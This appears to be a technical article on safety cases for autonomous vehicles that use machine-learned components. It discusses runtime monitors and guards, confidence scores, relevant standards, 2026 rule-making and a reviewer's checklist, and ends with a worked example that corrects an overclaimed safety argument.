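The monitor template by Bloomfield and colleagues covers a sensor that uses machine learning, such as a camera system that recognises traffic lights. The argument has three main claims: the sensor performs well enough, the guards detect when the system may leave its permitted region, and a recovery action brings it back. A side claim explains why these three together keep the system safe. Most of the difficult reasoning belongs there, because it has to show that a single fault cannot make both the sensor and the guards fail.

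The template divides the guards into three types:

| Guard | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the learned component | A light sensor detects that it is too dark for the camera |
| Health | Whether the component's internal state suggests trouble | A small change to the image reverses the answer |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set limits | A path breaks the minimum following distance |

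The monitor in the running example is a behaviour guard. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this type suits some components better than others. A tiny change in a network's input can greatly change its raw outputs, so it may be impossible to set sensible limits on them. A planned path is easier to check because it has a physical meaning. But a planner that switches erratically between two permitted paths may not trigger an alarm.

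Guards of the other two types often use a confidence score. One method trains the network to produce a score c alongside its prediction P. During training, the error is measured on the mixture cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer, so lowering c reduces the measured error. For example, if P is 0.6, T is 1 and c is 0.5, the mixture is 0.8. A separate penalty for low scores stops the network from always producing them. The score can help an environment guard recognise unfamiliar conditions, but it is not a probability. Engineers have to find a suitable threshold by testing, and do so again whenever the model changes.

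Another method, attribution-based confidence, makes small changes to the most influential parts of the input and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. If the network still classifies 93 of 100 altered images as a green light, the score is 0.93. This method suits a health guard but is a poor test of unfamiliar conditions, because the network may give the same wrong answer to all 100 images.

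Bloomfield and colleagues keep machine learning out of the guards in their example, since the guards need stronger assurance than the sensor.

The template also includes a table of defeaters from workshops with outside experts. One is that tests may reveal hazards the guard missed. The suggested response is to improve the guard or test it further, which is reasonable if the case claims only that the guard is reliable. But if the case claims that the guard may be perfect, one missed hazard refutes it. The company therefore has to decide which claim it is making before it starts testing.

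### Whether to trust the learned part

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts two ways to assure systems with learned components. On the dependability view, engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before they rely on it. They cannot do this for a large network, so they should rely on it as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards. On the trustworthiness view, they should gather evidence that the learned component itself behaves well.

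Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability view. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention tends to shift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". But they also recognise a difficulty with guards, since a car's guard has to know what is on the road and may need learned perception to find out. They therefore distinguish systems with assured guards from systems with unassured ones.

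Other approaches build a safety argument for the learned part. The University of York's AMLAS guidance builds it in stages, from safety requirements through data and training to verification and deployment. Bloomfield and colleagues include a similar template for the learned sensor, with claims about the algorithm, the training data and trials in simulation and on the road.

This evidence is useful, but in 2021 it could support only modest claims. For example, Bloomfield and colleagues considered it plausible that a tracking system could identify 80% of pedestrians who were visible for at least a second. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours. If perception alone had to meet the target of one collision in a million hours, it could miss only one in 10,000 of these pedestrians, but that tracker would miss 2,000. Perception has improved since then, but a company would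 need very strong evidence to show that it had closed a gap that large.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on the hazard. A simple guard can measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, so the dependability view works well there. Recognising a police officer's signal or a school bus's stop arm probably requires a learned component, so the safety case needs evidence about that component. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss the limits of emergency braking as a guard. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran into these limits when a car was in the oncoming lane and their guard could only stop it there.

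The planner also needs some evidence of its own, as Hobbs and colleagues warned, and ASTM advises designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor controller.

Littlewood and Rushby observed that a monitor is redundant if the safety case is sound, so it only guards against flaws in the case. But they had conventionally developed aircraft software in mind. For a learned planner, the company usually has no convincing argument without the monitor, and much of the case therefore depends on it. There may then be nothing else to catch a mistake in the monitor's own argument. A second team could reduce this risk by listing the hazards independently, before it sees the list used to write the monitor's rule.

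### What the standards ask

F3269 is the standard that deals most directly with this type of monitor. ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. It requires the designer to calculate the states in which the protection works:

coverage = (states in which some fallback works) ∩ (states in which some monitor works)

The symbol ∩ means that a state must be in both sets. "Coverage" here means a region of operation, not the share of accidents prevented. The designer has to show that the system operates only within this region.

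The formula could mislead a designer whose monitors check for different hazards. Suppose one monitor detects vehicles by day and night, and another detects pedestrians only by day. The formula counts a night-time state as covered if the fallback works there, because the vehicle monitor also works there, even though neither monitor would detect a pedestrian. A reviewer should ask for a separate calculation for each hazard.

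For road vehicles and process plants, several other standards affect the argument:

| Standard | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous products |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI components in road vehicles |
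| IEC 61511 | Second, 2016, amended 2017 | Safety systems in process plants |

ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. Requirements below A need only ordinary quality management (QM). A designer may split a D requirement between two parts, for example as B and B, or as D and QM. The D and QM split seems well suited to a learned planner, which could be developed to QM while the monitor and fallback meet D.

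The split works only if each part can meet the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. A monitor that stops only 90% of dangerous plans does not meet the requirement by itself. If the planner and monitor share a camera, they may not be independent enough.

IEC 61511 applies a similar principle to separating control from protection. Suppose a chemical plant's control system uses a level sensor to determine when to stop filling a tank. If that sensor sticks, the control system overfills the tank, and a safety system that uses the same sensor will not detect the problem. The standard therefore restricts such sharing unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable. By the same reasoning, the company would have to justify every sensor that feeds both the planner and the monitor.

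ISO 21448 covers failures that occur even though every part works as designed, such as a car missing a half-hidden pedestrian. Engineers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures, including ones they do not yet know about. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the learned component, including its data and training. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full standard requires.

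UL 4600 calls for a complete safety case and for safety performance indicators, measurements that can show when a claim in the case is no longer true. If the company claims at most one false alarm in 2,000 hours, the number of false alarms across the fleet is a natural indicator. Engineers should link it to that claim, so that a breach leads them to revise the case as well as the software.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, also asks for evidence about the learned part. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, sets objectives for "learning assurance", which covers data, training and performance on new inputs. The paper applies to systems that assist people or work with them, but not yet to more autonomous systems. It allows for extra protection, such as monitoring and a conventional backup, where the evidence about the learned part leaves too much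 doubt.

### Rule-making in 2026

The United States does not yet have a federal standard for how driverless cars must behave, so no such standard requires a monitor. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing such requirements. According to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026), NHTSA is spending $5 million on a three-year partnership with an arm of the engineering society SAE to gather data and create a national performance standard. NHTSA also plans to ask the public how to test driving behaviour objectively and repeatably.

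Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes proposed changes to the braking standard for cars without manual controls, which already affect the evidence for a fallback. Systems on board would have to control the brakes, so a company could not rely solely on braking commands from outside the car. This suits a monitored car, because its fallback should not depend on a network connection.

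The proposal would measure stopping distance from the moment the car transmits the electronic braking command. By that measure, the example car stops in about 28 m when braking at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s. If the whole half-second response delay comes before the command, the car travels another 7.5 m that the measure excludes. A company that relied only on the regulatory test would leave out the time the monitor needs to detect the hazard and decide to brake.

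Mondaq also reports that NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) reports that by late November the agency's plans included a proposal on lighting and a December workshop on automated driving. Neither would set requirements for monitors.

The Streetsblog article argues that the future standard should test what a car does when normal road rules conflict with the situation, as well as how it drives on average. Manufacturers would have to demonstrate a safe default action for situations such as emergency scenes and temporary roadworks. This would test the fallback directly and expose a rule that works only on ordinary roads.

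The United Nations has taken a broader approach in its draft global rules for automated driving, which rely on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting after the car enters service. The UN's working party on automated vehicles approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the UN's vehicle-regulation forum for a planned vote in June. A monitor could supply evidence for the safety case, but the manufacturer would still have to justify the whole car's behaviour.

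### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can learn a lot by asking for specific documents before reading the company's argument.

| Ask for | Look more closely if |
|---|---|
| The exact top claim | It leaves out speeds, weather, roads or who counts as being at fault |
| The hazard list | "Monitor" appears beside a hazard that no rule covers |
| The data behind each number in the rule | The numbers describe typical braking or typical sensor errors |
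| A diagram of every sensor, clock, map and power supply | The planner and monitor share one, but the case has no estimate for its failure |
| A list of everything that can move the car | Remote control, parking or maintenance tools are missing |
| Timing results at full load | The company reports an average, or has no independent timer |
| Videos and data from fallback tests | Every test starts on a straight, dry road at a steady speed |
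| All collisions after interventions | The company removed those it blamed on other drivers |
| Software versions for every test | The planner in the tests differs from the one in the cars |
| Objections that the team considered | The list is empty, or every answer promises future work |

The reviewer should also trace a few results back to the raw data. A safety case with a sound structure can still depend on a test that somebody set up wrongly.

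### A flawed argument and its correction

Suppose the company's safety case contains this passage:

> Engineers have proved that the monitor is correct. In two million km, it intervened 40 times and the car had no collisions, so it prevented 40 collisions. We have since retrained the planner, and interventions have halved. The monitor is unchanged, so the car is now safer.

The proof shows that the monitor enforces its rule when its inputs are correct. It does not show that the rule covers every hazard or that the sensors detect every hazard. The monitor may also intervene when no collision would have followed, so the company has to rerun the 40 scenes without it to see what would have happened. If six of the reruns end in a collision, the company can claim at most six prevented collisions.

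The collision-free driving shows, with 95% confidence, that the car has fewer than one collision per 670,000 km, or about 12,000 hours at 15 m/s. The target is one collision per million hours, a rate about 80 times lower, so the driving is evidence of safety but not enough to show that the car meets the target.

The fall in interventions does not show that the retrained car is safer. The new planner may make fewer mistakes, or it may make more of the kind the monitor cannot detect. An honest version of the passage would read:

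> With the old planner, the car had no collisions in two million km. This supports a collision rate below one per 670,000 km in the trial conditions, but our target is much lower. Simulated reruns suggest that the monitor prevented about six collisions. We have not yet measured the new planner's collision rate with the monitor running, so we make no claim about its safety and will not release it until we have tested the two together.
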